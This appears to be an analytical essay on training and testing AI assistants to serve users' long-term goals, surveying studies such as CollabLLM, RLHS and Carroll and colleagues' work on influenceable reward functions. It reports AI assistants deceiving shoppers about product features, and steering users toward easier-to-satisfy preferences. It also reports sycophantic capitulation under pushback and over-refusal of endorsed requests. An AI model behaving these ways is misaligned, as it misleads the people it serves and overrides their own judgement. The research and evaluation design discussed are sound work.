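Instead of asking people for ratings, a developer could measure how much they use a product, but the products people use most aren't always the ones that benefit them most. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows this with a model of someone browsing an online platform. The user has an impulsive side and a deliberate side, and the platform aims to benefit the deliberate one.

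The user looks at one item after another. While the deliberate side is still interested, an item is worth v to it on average. Looking at an item always means giving up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, the deliberate side stays interested with probability q. The impulsive side makes the user go on to the next item with probability p, whether or not the deliberate side is still interested. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness".

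The deliberate side enjoys an average of 1/(1 − q) items, and the impulsive side then keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p). So for someone who visits the platform:

- average items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- average benefit per session = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, and the platform gradually makes its content more moreish:

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Benefit per session |
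|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 (5/6) | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Sessions double in length while the benefit falls to zero. At 0.9, a visit would be worth −4, so the user's deliberate side stops visiting. The platform's metrics would improve steadily until the user suddenly quit.

The platform could also have reached eight items per session by making the content interesting for longer. If p is 0 and q rises to 0.875, the user looks at eight items and gets a benefit of 8, compared with 2 in the table. Sessions are equally long in both cases, so the platform can't tell from their length which change it has made.

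Moreish content isn't always bad, because it may also be more enjoyable. For example, if v is 2 + 0.8p, benefit rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then starts to fall.

The model illustrates a possibility but doesn't measure how often it happens. It treats the deliberate side's preferences as the person's real ones, an assumption open to the objections to two-system models described earlier. It also assumes that people can estimate in advance whether a visit will be worthwhile, but someone who underestimated how moreish the content was might keep making visits that weren't.

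An assistant trained to increase use could have the same effect on Ana through messages instead of videos. It would score worse for settling her question in one reply than for keeping her talking until midnight.

### Looking further ahead in a conversation

A reply can be valuable because of what it leads to. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained a model on this idea. For each reply the model might give, they simulate several ways in which the conversation could continue, score each resulting conversation, and use the average score as the reward for that reply:

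reward for a reply = average of R(whole conversation, user's goal) over the simulated continuations

The score R has three parts. The first measures how well the final document, program or answer matches a reference solution. The second is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of qualities such as how engaging the conversation was. The third is a penalty of up to 1 for making the user read and write too much. A separate language model plays the user, whose goal stays fixed. Simulating whole conversations would take a lot of computation, so Wu and colleagues simulate only a few turns ahead.

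In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply immediately provides code that also removes common words, without asking whether the user wants that. Another asks what the user needs. The code scores higher if only the helpfulness of the reply itself is counted, but the question scores higher if the next two or three turns are included, because the user's answer leads to a program that works.

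They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model from Meta, and compared them with the untrained model and with the same model under instructions to ask more questions. The last column below shows the version they use for their headline comparisons:

| | Untrained | Told to ask questions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: similarity to the reference (out of 100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
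| Programs that passed their tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Correct answers to hard maths problems | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Documents: interactivity (out of 100) | 46 | 62 | 92 |

Wu and colleagues report an average relative gain of 18.5% in task performance, but the starting scores were low, and the absolute gains are between 1.8 and 4 points. Interactivity improved much more, which is less surprising because the reward included a similar rating. On the document task, they also trained versions on the same kinds of score without simulating future turns. These versions did worse, which is better evidence that looking ahead helped.

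In the study with real people, 201 participants each wrote a document with one of the three assistants. Those who used CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied than those who used the untrained model, and took 10.4% less time. One participant complained that the untrained model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything".

Training to look ahead also made the model ask more unnecessary questions. On a separate test, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the untrained model, but it also asked on 28% of clear questions, compared with 10%. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) tries to make questions more worthwhile by training against both patient and impatient users, though these users are simulated too.

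"Long-term" in this work means later in the same conversation, and conversations in the study with people lasted 28 minutes on average. Ana's conversation on Wednesday would end long before Thursday morning. The result would also depend on which goal the developer gave the simulated Ana. If her goal was to watch an episode, the assistant would learn to lift the block more efficiently.

Molinaro and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, adding their record of goals to the method, so that feedback on a reply reflects the broader aims it was meant to serve, across separate tasks and sessions. For Ana, a reply about the block could then earn a reward for helping with the chapter.

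### Rating the help after its consequences

Developers could also wait to ask for a rating until the person knows the consequences of the assistant's response. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call this hindsight feedback in *RLHS*, and they simulate the consequences to avoid exposing people to real ones.

The argument starts from the difference between two estimates of how useful a reply was. The foresight value is based on what the user expects to happen after reading the reply, so an assistant can raise it by making her too optimistic. The hindsight value is based on a simulation of what happens after she acts. For example, persuading a customer that a television has 8K resolution doesn't change the resolution of the television in the simulation.

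They tested this mainly in a simulated shop. The assistant could see the prices and features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. A purchase that didn't meet the customer's requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and compared the assistant's replies, producing 10,000 comparisons for training.

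With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell below zero. The assistant learned to claim that products met requirements when they didn't. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction and value rose together.

Liang and colleagues then gave 200 people a requirement and had them shop with one of the two assistants. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could then return it.

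| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants about equally before they learned the outcome, so a developer who looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the one that served customers better.

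The benefits partly carried over to other tasks. On a benchmark of general trustworthiness, the average score for avoiding made-up claims was 0.44 for the original model, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training on hindsight. Sycophancy changed little, with scores of 0.685, 0.700 and 0.667 respectively (lower is better).

The study with people covered only ten shopping scenarios with replies written in advance. The researchers also set the requirement, so participants didn't have to work out what they wanted, and it was easy to check whether a television had 8K resolution. Ana's evening is harder to score. Regret can also change with time, so a developer simulating her hindsight would have to decide how long after the evening to set the simulation.

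Liang and colleagues argue that the method works even if the simulation contains errors, because the assistant's replies can't influence those errors and so it has no incentive to mislead the user. But the simulation can still be inaccurate. If the simulator assumed that Ana wrote well after five hours' sleep, even an honest assistant would learn to lift the block. Liang and colleagues also accept that a simple simulation may fail to capture longer processes with several stages, and writing a dissertation is one.

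### Learning from what happens to real people

An alternative to simulation is to train an assistant on what happens to users weeks or months later. Searches found no work from 2026 that did this, though companies may do it without publishing it.

The closest work found is *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), which describes a system for recommending posts on Pinterest. Ideally, the system would earn a reward if the user came back within a set period, but in practice it learns from earlier behaviour that serves as a proxy for returning. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, returning is better evidence of benefit than a long session, because the user's deliberate side decides whether to visit. But returning shows only that a visit seems worth more than nothing to the user, who would still come back if the benefit had fallen from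 5 to 1.

One difficulty with training on later outcomes is the delay. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) notes that signs of users' real satisfaction take days or weeks to appear, and are noisy and sparse even then. Ana's deadline is six weeks away, and the effect on her career could take years to show. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so an outcome measured after six months would often concern a version the company had already replaced.

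It is also hard to know which replies deserve credit or blame. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. If the assistant sends Ana 20 replies a day for six weeks, it will have sent 840 by her deadline. Whether she finishes on time is a single yes or no, and it also depends on her supervisor, her health and how hard the chapter is.

In a simulation, researchers can replay the same situation with different decisions, which they can't do with a real day like Ana's Wednesday. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) restores a simulated business to a particular morning and runs it forward four times with the same future random events, so that any difference comes from the agent's decisions. When success is rare, the model may still have no successes to learn from. If 5% of attempts succeed, all four will fail 81% of the time.

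A company could instead randomly assign users to different policies and compare their average outcomes. Suppose giving reminders raised the share of students who finished on time from 69% to 70%. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 33,000 students under each policy. A large company could do this, but it would be experimenting on people's dissertations, and the result wouldn't show whether the reminders were good for Ana.

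Missing data is another problem. Suppose an assistant helps 600 people and harms 400. Three months later, 90% of the first group but only 30% of the second are still there to answer a survey. The assistant helped 540 of the 660 who answer, so it will seem to have helped 82% of its users rather than 60%. People may also leave for good reasons. Ana, for example, might cancel her subscription because she has finished her dissertation, and a developer that counted every departure as a failure would penalise the assistant for that.

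Even people who stay often don't say whether the help was good. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), which studies a small language model that learns from users' reactions, treats silence and moving on without a word as no clear verdict. This avoids guessing, but the model then learns only from people who react clearly.

Simulated users never drop out, but they may share the assistant's mistakes. Language models learn from similar text, so if both the assistant and the simulated Ana have learned that people work best under pressure, her feedback won't correct the assistant. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reduces this risk by training simulators on records of real conversations. The simulators also produce the user's unspoken reactions, since a disappointed person may just rephrase a request without complaining. Their ratings match human judgements better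 than those of models only instructed to act like users. But the records don't show what happened to people after the conversations.

### When changing the person pays

Even if a developer overcame all these difficulties and could measure exactly how satisfied Ana would be over the next six weeks, training on that measure might still go wrong. An assistant can raise her satisfaction either by serving her goals better or by steering her toward goals that are easier to satisfy.

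*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example close to Ana's. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's developer has trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling satisfied, which would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

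#### The formal setting

Computer scientists usually describe this kind of problem with a set of situations, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads to each new situation, and one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace the fixed reward function with a family of them. Each belongs to a different state of the person's mind, θ (theta), which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can now change θ as well as the outside world:

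P(next situation, next θ | current situation, current θ, action)

Different versions of Ana can therefore give the same evening different scores. Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous if no single way of acting is best according to every θ she could reach. The developer then has to choose which versions' scores to add up, and can't settle that choice by collecting more data about Ana.

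By their definition, an assistant influences someone's reward function if that function develops differently than it would have if the assistant had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal way of pursuing it influences the person's reward function.

Suppose Ana rates an evening 6 if the assistant helps her write her dissertation chapter. If it encourages her to relax instead, she rates each of the first five evenings 3, then stops caring about the chapter and rates each later evening 9. Over 30 weeknights, helping her write earns 30 × 6 = 180 points, while encouraging her to relax earns 5 × 3 + 25 × 9 = 240. An assistant that maximises the total of her ratings will therefore persuade her to stop caring about the chapter.

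Over seven nights, helping her write would score 42 points and changing her mind only 33. Changing her mind scores higher only if the assistant plans for more than ten nights. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for simple cases where the person can change once and not change back. An assistant that plans far enough ahead always has an incentive to change the person if the changed person's average reward can be higher than any average it could achieve without changing her.

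So a longer horizon can make this problem worse, even though it helps with the problem of relying on immediate approval. A short horizon is also risky because some content, such as clickbait, pleases people at first but later makes them trust a platform less. A system that optimizes only for the next click will keep recommending clickbait, while one that optimizes over a longer period has an incentive to stop.

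#### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and find that each one either can reward unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at each moment | It can pay to make her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person as she is at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing, so it can pay even more |
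| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | It can lock in old preferences and make her unhappy later |
| Natural shifts | The person as she would have become without the system | It gives up on helping her develop better preferences, and can still reward unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how her preferences develop | Often the system can only do nothing |
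| Myopic reward | The person now, with no regard for later | It can still reward influence that works at once, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person that somebody has judged correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing its goals can still change her |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person, each of which must do at least as well as if the system did nothing | Often the system can only do nothing |

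They compare ordinary training on human ratings to the final-reward objective, because people judge a response after it may have persuaded them. Sycophancy would then be a small case of influencing the judge. Hindsight feedback also relies on a later judgement, so it could have the same weakness if the help changed what the person valued. In Liang and colleagues' shop, the requirement stayed fixed, so their results don't test this.

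In the example, an assistant scored by Ana's goals at the start would help her write, because research-minded Ana would give 180 points to 30 evenings of writing and only 90 to 30 evenings of relaxing. But if she later decided, for good reasons of her own, to become a teacher, the assistant would still score higher by steering her back towards research.

Acting on a person's initial preferences can also make them miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate it once he became one. An assistant that followed his original ambition would encourage him to write poetry and then keep him writing after he came to hate it. Regular reviews may not solve the problem, because someone whose preferences the system has locked in may confirm them each time.

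ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose, allows influence only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as having no system. Among the policies that pass this test, it picks one for which no alternative would be better for one version of the person without being worse for another. This resembles Bernheim and Rangel's rule of counting only the choices that agree, and has a similar weakness. If the Ana of Wednesday night would rather have spent the six weeks without a block, the assistant couldn't have set one up on Sunday.

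The analysis assumes that the designer knows every state of mind the person could reach and how each action would change the person's state of mind. No developer knows this, but the objectives fail even with that knowledge. The examples are deliberately simple, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. The framework also has no direct way to represent what Ana wants to want, although including this might help distinguish welcome influence from manipulation.

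Carroll and colleagues don't conclude that developers should rule out all influence, since people use tutors and therapists partly to change. They point out that people help one another acceptably without a complete theory of changing selves, and they hope AI systems can too. A developer still has to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable.

### Do assistants change what people want?

There is some evidence, though mostly on a small scale, that AI systems shape the requirements of people's work. Molinaro and colleagues cite Kim and colleagues (2026) as showing that this happens in ways people don't always recognise. For instance, Ana might ask for help with an outline and end up with a chapter that has to answer a question she hadn't planned to ask.

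Changing the requirements of a chapter is very different from changing what someone wants from her life. Ana's new question may also be better than her old one. Molinaro and colleagues note that discovering a more important goal can be a good result even if the person does less of what she set out to do. They suggest that a record of who proposed each change would help researchers learn whether people notice and approve of these contributions.

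It would be harder to show that an assistant had changed someone's long-term goals. If Ana gave up research after a year of using one, she might have done so anyway, as many doctoral students do. The influence could also be unintentional. For example, the assistant might praise her teaching plans slightly more warmly than her research plans because earlier users had rated that kind of answer more highly.

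People may resist influence they can see. Participants in Chi and colleagues' experiment were less likely to act on goals an AI had written for them, but they knew they hadn't written them. If hundreds of short conversations gradually led Ana to prefer teaching, she would probably think it was her own idea.

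## Testing whether an assistant serves longer-term goals

Ana could be happy with an assistant that had gradually changed what she wants, so her satisfaction doesn't show that the assistant serves her goals. Developers need other evidence, and how much they can conclude from it depends on its source.

Simulated conversations are cheap and easy to repeat, but they show only what an assistant does, not how that affects people. Experiments on people can show that an assistant caused a change, though most are short. Observations of real use can cover months or years but rarely establish causes. Tempo's evaluation doesn't provide evidence of long-term effects, because it tested whether a system could identify people's goals, not whether it helped anyone reach them.

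### Ten rounds of pushback

*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) introduces GoalPref-Bench, a benchmark of 250 scenarios in which a person's current preference works against one of her long-term goals. In one, a taste for extreme workouts conflicts with the need to avoid injury. The language model GPT-4o wrote out each scenario in detail, including the reasons for favouring the goal and for favouring the preference.

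In the main test, one copy of the model Qwen3 235B plays an adviser who argues for the long-term goal. Another copy plays the user, who disagrees for ten rounds. The adviser's instructions allow it to keep its position or reconsider. After each round, a different model, GPT-4o-mini, judges whether the adviser's reply is still aligned with the long-term goal.

Kelley and Riedl compared three versions of this conversation. In the generic version, the adviser knows nothing about the user. In the second, it receives a short profile with details such as age, education, employment and personality. In the third, the user supports each objection with invented personal experience that fits the profile.

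The odds that the adviser sided with the immediate preference rose by about 42% with each round of the conversation. A profile alone made no detectable difference, but when the user cited personal experience, the odds were about 4.6 times as high as in the generic version. This difference wasn't due to length, since all the objections were between 150 and 200 words long.

To illustrate these ratios, suppose the adviser has a 10% chance of giving way in the first round. If the odds rise by 42% with each round, the chance reaches 72% by the tenth. If the adviser has a 10% chance of giving way to a generic objection, an objection from experience would raise that to 34%. The second ratio may differ between early and late rounds, because the statistical model allowed the gap between the two kinds of objection to change.

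Profiles can still do harm. In separate tests of single replies from nine models, adding a profile made the models more likely to challenge the way a person had framed a request for advice, but in debates it made them more open to the user's opinion. An assistant that stands firm in one kind of conversation may not do so in another, so developers should test it on requests like Ana's.

The ten-round test has several limits. It used only one model, which played both the user and the assistant, so the model may have been unusually receptive to arguments written in its own style. Another model judged the results. Real people might also behave quite differently from the simulated user, which never quits out of boredom or tiredness. If Ana usually drops a request after two refusals, the assistant's behavior in the tenth round hardly matters.

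The more basic problem is that the benchmark assumes the long-term goal should take priority, so an adviser that ignored everything the user said would get a perfect score. A user's personal experience is sometimes a good reason for an assistant to change its advice. If Ana says that she has watched one episode on each of the last four Wednesdays and written well every Thursday, the assistant should take that seriously. The simulated user invented its experiences and would have objected whatever the adviser said, but the adviser had no way of knowing this.

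### Help now and performance later

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials, with 1,222 people in total, on what happens to people after they use an assistant and then lose it.

In the first trial, participants worked through 15 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar disappeared without warning before the last three problems. The control group did all 15 without help. Everyone could skip any problem and received the same pay regardless of score, so Liu and colleagues treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

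This trial's exclusion rule was flawed. The researchers dropped people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could reach three by copying the AI's answers. The final analysis included 97% of the AI group but only 74% of the control group, so the remaining control participants may have been better at fractions to begin with than those in the AI group.

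The second trial fixed this by testing everyone on three easy problems before the assistant appeared and excluding people based on their results. It also gave the control group a sidebar of worked solutions they had already seen, and removed it at the same point as the assistant. The third trial had a similar design but used reading-comprehension questions.

| | Fractions, first trial | Fractions, second trial | Reading |
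|---|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 305 | 585 | 168 |
| Problems with the assistant, then without | 12, then 3 | 11, then 3 | 5, then 3 |
| Solved without help: AI group | 57% | 71% | 76% |
| Solved without help: control group | 74% | 77% | 89% |
| Skipped: AI group | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Skipped: control group | 11% | 7% | 1% |

Participants in the fraction trials solved more problems than the control group while they had the assistant, but once they lost it, they did worse than people who had never had it. A developer who looked only at the assisted scores would have thought the assistant was simply helping.

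For fractions, the second trial gives the more reliable estimate, and its effects are smaller. The gap in correct answers is 6 percentage points, and the gap in skipping could easily be due to chance. Both gaps are clearer for reading, though fewer people took part.

Even the second trial may slightly overstate how much general ability people lost. One of its three final problems was an exact repeat of an earlier one, and people who had solved it themselves were presumably more likely to remember how. The skipping is also hard to interpret, because some participants may have skipped problems out of irritation. Losing an assistant that supplies complete answers is more annoying than losing three worked examples.

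The trials also don't show how long the effect lasts. Participants used the assistant for about 15 minutes at most, and the researchers tested them immediately afterwards. Liu and colleagues cite *ChatGPT as a Cognitive Crutch* (Barcaui, 2025) as finding a more lasting decline among undergraduates who had used AI for coursework.

They suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner. After seeing an assistant solve problems in seconds, a person may feel that normal effort is excessive. She also gets less chance to discover what she can do alone. Ana could face both problems if the assistant drafted every difficult paragraph of her chapter, and she might then need it for the next chapter too.

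But the trials measured a skill, and people don't want to keep every skill. Participants joined to earn about three dollars and may not have cared about getting better at fractions. Ana needs to be able to build an argument if she wants a career in research, but she might be happy never to format a reference again.

#### Whether the form of help matters

At the end of the second trial, participants in the AI group said how they had mainly used the assistant.

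| | People | Solved without help | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Asked for hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Did not use it | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Control group | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People who asked for hints did about as well as the control group, while those who asked for answers did worse. This suggests hints are safer, but participants chose how to use the assistant, and people who ask for hints may be more interested in learning.

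The table shows how much such choices can matter. The 37 people who said they didn't use the assistant solved 12 percentage points more of the problems than the control group. Neither group had the assistant's help, so using AI can't explain the gap. More likely, people who ignore an available source of answers are unusually confident or conscientious. The groups had similar scores on the three easy problems at the start, but those problems may have been too easy to reveal this difference.

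Researchers have to assign the form of help themselves to find out whether it matters. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues did this in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025). According to Liu and colleagues, high-school students who practised maths with GPT-4 did worse when they later worked without it, but a version designed as a tutor partly prevented the harm. The tutor guided students towards a solution without giving the answer. This study is better evidence than the table that the form of help matters, because the students didn't choose which version they used.

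A tutor of this kind still has to know when to withhold an answer. Withholding the answer would suit Ana when she is learning a statistical method she will use for years. If she needs to convert a file to another format at midnight, it would only keep her up later.

### Two weeks without an assistant

An assistant can also affect goals unrelated to the task it is helping with. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either 14 days or one day.

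Participants who stopped using AI for two weeks became less lonely than the others, met more people in person and spent more time socialising. The reduction in loneliness lasted at least until two weeks after they resumed using AI. Most participants had used AI mainly for productivity rather than company. Some said that during the break they had asked other people for help with things they would otherwise have given to an assistant.

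The estimated effect on loneliness is modest, and the evidence for it is only moderately strong (p = 0.03 at the end of the two weeks). Participants also knew they were taking a break from AI and may have made an extra effort to see people. But the result shows why a test should cover more than the task. If Ana used to ring her father whenever she was stuck on a statistics problem, an assistant that solved the problem faster would help with her chapter but remove a reason to call home. This might go unnoticed, because she would never have listed those calls as a way of staying close to her family.

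The experiment compares having an assistant with not having one, so it can't show whether a better-designed assistant would avoid the problem. To test that, researchers would have to assign people to different assistants for weeks.

### What users say about their lives

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) covers Claude users over a longer period. According to Anews' *Intentional Claude users report higher well-being, Anthropic study finds* (2026), 2,192 people completed a survey in March, and 624 answered again in September. They reported how satisfied they were with their lives and relationships, how well they knew themselves, and how capable they felt.

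People who used AI deliberately and felt in control of it tended to score higher on all of these. The strongest correlation was with self-knowledge, at 0.36 according to Huxiu's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), so either measure accounts for about 13% of the variation in the other. The time people spent using Claude had almost no relationship with their wellbeing. As in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a developer can't tell from the amount of use whether its product is good for people. Heavy use may have helped some people and harmed others, which would leave no visible link on average.

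The link with deliberate use might exist because using AI deliberately improves people's lives, or because people whose lives are going well find it easier to use AI deliberately. Somebody with a secure job and enough sleep could also score well on both for reasons unrelated to AI. People who like to describe themselves favourably might do so in both parts of a questionnaire. Anthropic acknowledges that an observational study can't settle which of the two affects the other, or whether something else affects both.

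#### Feeling capable and being capable

How capable people felt was the only measure that changed significantly over the six months. It fell from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale, and by 0.27 among those aged 18 to 24. This resembles the loss of skill in the persistence trials, but Anews reports that changes in people's use of Claude didn't explain the fall. If anything, people who used it more felt slightly more capable. Many young people also start a course or a job around September, which might make them feel less capable.

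Asking people how capable they feel may be a poor way to detect lost skills. HuffPost Greece's *Οι νέοι νιώθουν λιγότερο ικανοί μέσα σε έξι μήνες* reports that people who thought they had lost a skill since they began using AI didn't rate their own capabilities lower than others rated theirs. The researchers suspect that many people now count what they can do with AI's help among their own capabilities. Ana could truthfully say she has never felt more capable of writing a chapter, even if she couldn't write one without the assistant. Detecting this would require testing her without it.

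#### Who took part and who asked

Anthropic paid volunteers to take part, and heavy users and paying customers were overrepresented. Diario TI's *Anthropic* lists further limits that the company acknowledges. The study had no comparison group of people who don't use Claude, and it used the company's own questions instead of established scales. Only 28% of participants completed the second survey, and those who had cut down on Claude were more likely to drop out, so its results may make Claude look better than it was.

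The product also changed during the study. HuffPost Greece reports that in the spring, Claude gave sycophantic replies in 8% of women's conversations and 2.6% of men's. By September these figures had fallen to 1% and 0.5%, so anyone who answered both surveys was describing experiences with two rather different assistants.

Anthropic sells the product it studied, and Diario TI notes that nobody outside the company had reviewed the work. Neither fact shows that the figures are wrong, and Anthropic did publish the unwelcome finding about young people. But Anthropic chose the questions, and a company might not think to ask one whose answer would mainly help people who want to stop using its product.

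Anthropic has also let research groups at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR study about 250,000 Claude conversations to answer their own questions. This addresses the problem of Anthropic choosing the questions, but it doesn't show how the people in those conversations fared afterwards. Researchers would need to contact them to find out.

User ratings of conversations can also mislead. The Decoder describes an Anthropic study that searched about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment", meaning interactions that could undermine people's control over their own judgements and decisions. Users initially rated such interactions positively.

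### Showing people their own record

People may judge an assistant differently once they see how they have used it. For *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) asked 52 people to upload their past conversations with ChatGPT or Claude, which totaled about 140,000 messages over nearly four years.

The researchers used a language model to pick out the subjective, personal questions and sort them into two groups. In one, the person asked the AI for a judgement or a decision, which Cheng and colleagues call using it as an oracle. In the other, the person asked for help working something out for herself. "Make a plan for what I should do this evening" is an oracle question, but asking for some options for the evening is not. The share of oracle questions grew over the period.

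Participants often misjudged how they used AI. Before seeing the analysis, they ranked the ways they used it, and only 12 of the 52 correctly identified their most common one. They tended to underestimate how often they used AI as an oracle and overestimate how often they asked for help with thinking. After seeing the results, one wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!"

When asked how much they used AI compared with their ideal, 23 participants said more than they wanted, 25 said about the right amount, and 4 said less. When asked what they would change, 19 said they meant to rely on it less as an oracle, while 7 wanted to use it more widely.

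The study doesn't show that the analysis changed anyone's opinion, because participants answered the question about their ideal use only after seeing the charts, and no group answered it without them. The charts also described oracle questions as "Tell me what to think or do", a label few people would want applied to them. Yet the category includes asking an AI to draft an email to a professor requesting an extension because of illness, which may save time without giving up any judgement.

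Self-selection is a problem here as well. Of the 139 people who qualified for the study, only 52 completed it. The others may have disliked sharing their conversations or found downloading them a nuisance, and those who finished may have been unusually curious about their habits. We also don't know whether the 19 who, like Ana on Sunday, intended to change actually did.

The method is still useful for testing an assistant. If a developer asks Ana whether she is happy with how the assistant handles her evenings, she will answer from memory, and she may mostly remember last night. Her answer will be better informed if the developer first shows her that she asked to lift the block on 14 of the last 20 weeknights and wrote before 10:00 on only 3 of the mornings that followed. The summary would also need to include her good mornings and free evenings, or it would lead her towards the answer the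 developer expected.

### Planning with ChatGPT

Interviews can uncover problems that a survey doesn't ask about. In *Your plan may succeed, but what about failure?*, Wang and Liu (2025) watched 14 people use ChatGPT to plan a long-term task of their choice, such as changing career or living more healthily, and interviewed them about it. Each session lasted about two hours.

Participants found ChatGPT good at breaking a large goal into steps, suggesting ideas and keeping them motivated. But its plans were often generic or idealised, and people had to adapt them to their own circumstances. They wanted it to be more open about uncertainty and the possibility of failure. Leaving these out would be a serious fault in a plan for Ana's chapter, because a schedule that assumes she will write every weekday morning for six weeks may look helpful at first but be useless after the first bad night.

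The setup may explain some of the complaints. The researchers turned off ChatGPT's memory, so it knew only what participants told it during the session, and some participants used prompts that the researchers had written. The researchers recruited half of the participants through mailing lists and professional contacts in their field, and the rest through Reddit. Most importantly, the study covered how participants made plans but not how the plans turned out, so we can't tell whether the plans that impressed people during the interview worked better than the others.

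### A test plan for Ana's assistant

A developer could start with simulated conversations, since nobody suffers if the assistant does badly in them. The scenarios should come in pairs that share the same request but call for different responses. In one version, Ana is tired and gives the excuse she predicted on Sunday. In the other, her brother is free only tonight.

Suppose the test contains 100 requests to lift the block, of which 60 are requests Ana endorses and 40 are lapses. The developer compares three hypothetical assistants using the values from the earlier calculation. Complying is worth 2 if Ana endorses the request and −6 if it is a lapse, while refusing is worth −4 if she endorses it and 3 if it is a lapse.

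| | Lapses it indulges | Endorsed requests it refuses | Keeps the block on | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always complies | 40 | 0 | 0% | −120 |
| Always refuses | 0 | 60 | 100% | −120 |
| Considers the reason | 16 | 6 | 30% | 60 |

A benchmark that counted only how often the assistant protected the block would rank the second assistant first. Reporting the two kinds of error separately avoids this and shows whether a new version has become less indulgent only by refusing everybody more often.

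#### A trial with students

The next step would be a randomised trial with doctoral students who each have a chapter due in six weeks. One group would get an assistant that lifts a website block on request. Another would get one that first mentions the student's recent mornings and then lets her decide. A comparison group would use only a website blocker. If 60% of the comparison group finished on time, the trial would need about 150 students in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 75%.

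Before the trial, each student would write down her goals under several headings, the skills she wants to keep, and the kinds of request that she would count as lapses. The researchers would then measure:

| | Measure | When |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term goals | Whether she got what she asked for, and how much trouble it took | Immediately |
| Medium-term goals | Whether she finished the chapter, and its quality according to a reader who doesn't know her group | At six weeks |
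| Long-term goals | Whether she is still pursuing her aims, how close she is to her family, and why she has dropped any aim | At six months, then yearly |
| Later endorsement | Whether she approves of how the assistant responded | At noon the next day, at six weeks and at six months |
| Performance without the assistant | How well she writes and keeps to her own bedtime | In the week after the deadline, and again a month later |

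To measure later endorsement, the researchers should show her a record of what happened, including what she asked for and how the next day went. Her opinion may change over time, so they should report every answer she gives, not only the last.

Her approval could also result from the assistant's influence, and the comparison group is most useful for detecting this. Suppose after a year 10% of the comparison group have given up on a research career, but 20% of the students with one of the assistants have. Each student may sincerely believe she made up her own mind, and the researchers couldn't tell which students the assistant had influenced, but random assignment would show that it had influenced some. Detecting a difference of that size reliably would take about 200 students in each group. The researchers would then have to read the conversations to see whether the assistant had helped students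 think clearly about their careers or had praised one option more warmly than another.

In the week without help, every group should lose its software, including the comparison group's blocker. The researchers should test only the skills that a student said she wanted to keep. If Ana wanted to become better at structuring an argument and has become worse, that is a failure, even if her chapter was excellent. Forgetting how to format references probably isn't a failure. The second test a month later would show whether any decline was more than a brief reaction to losing the assistant.

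#### Too strict or too lenient

Neither fault is obvious from the number of finished chapters. An assistant may be too strict if students:

- say the next day that it was wrong to resist a request;
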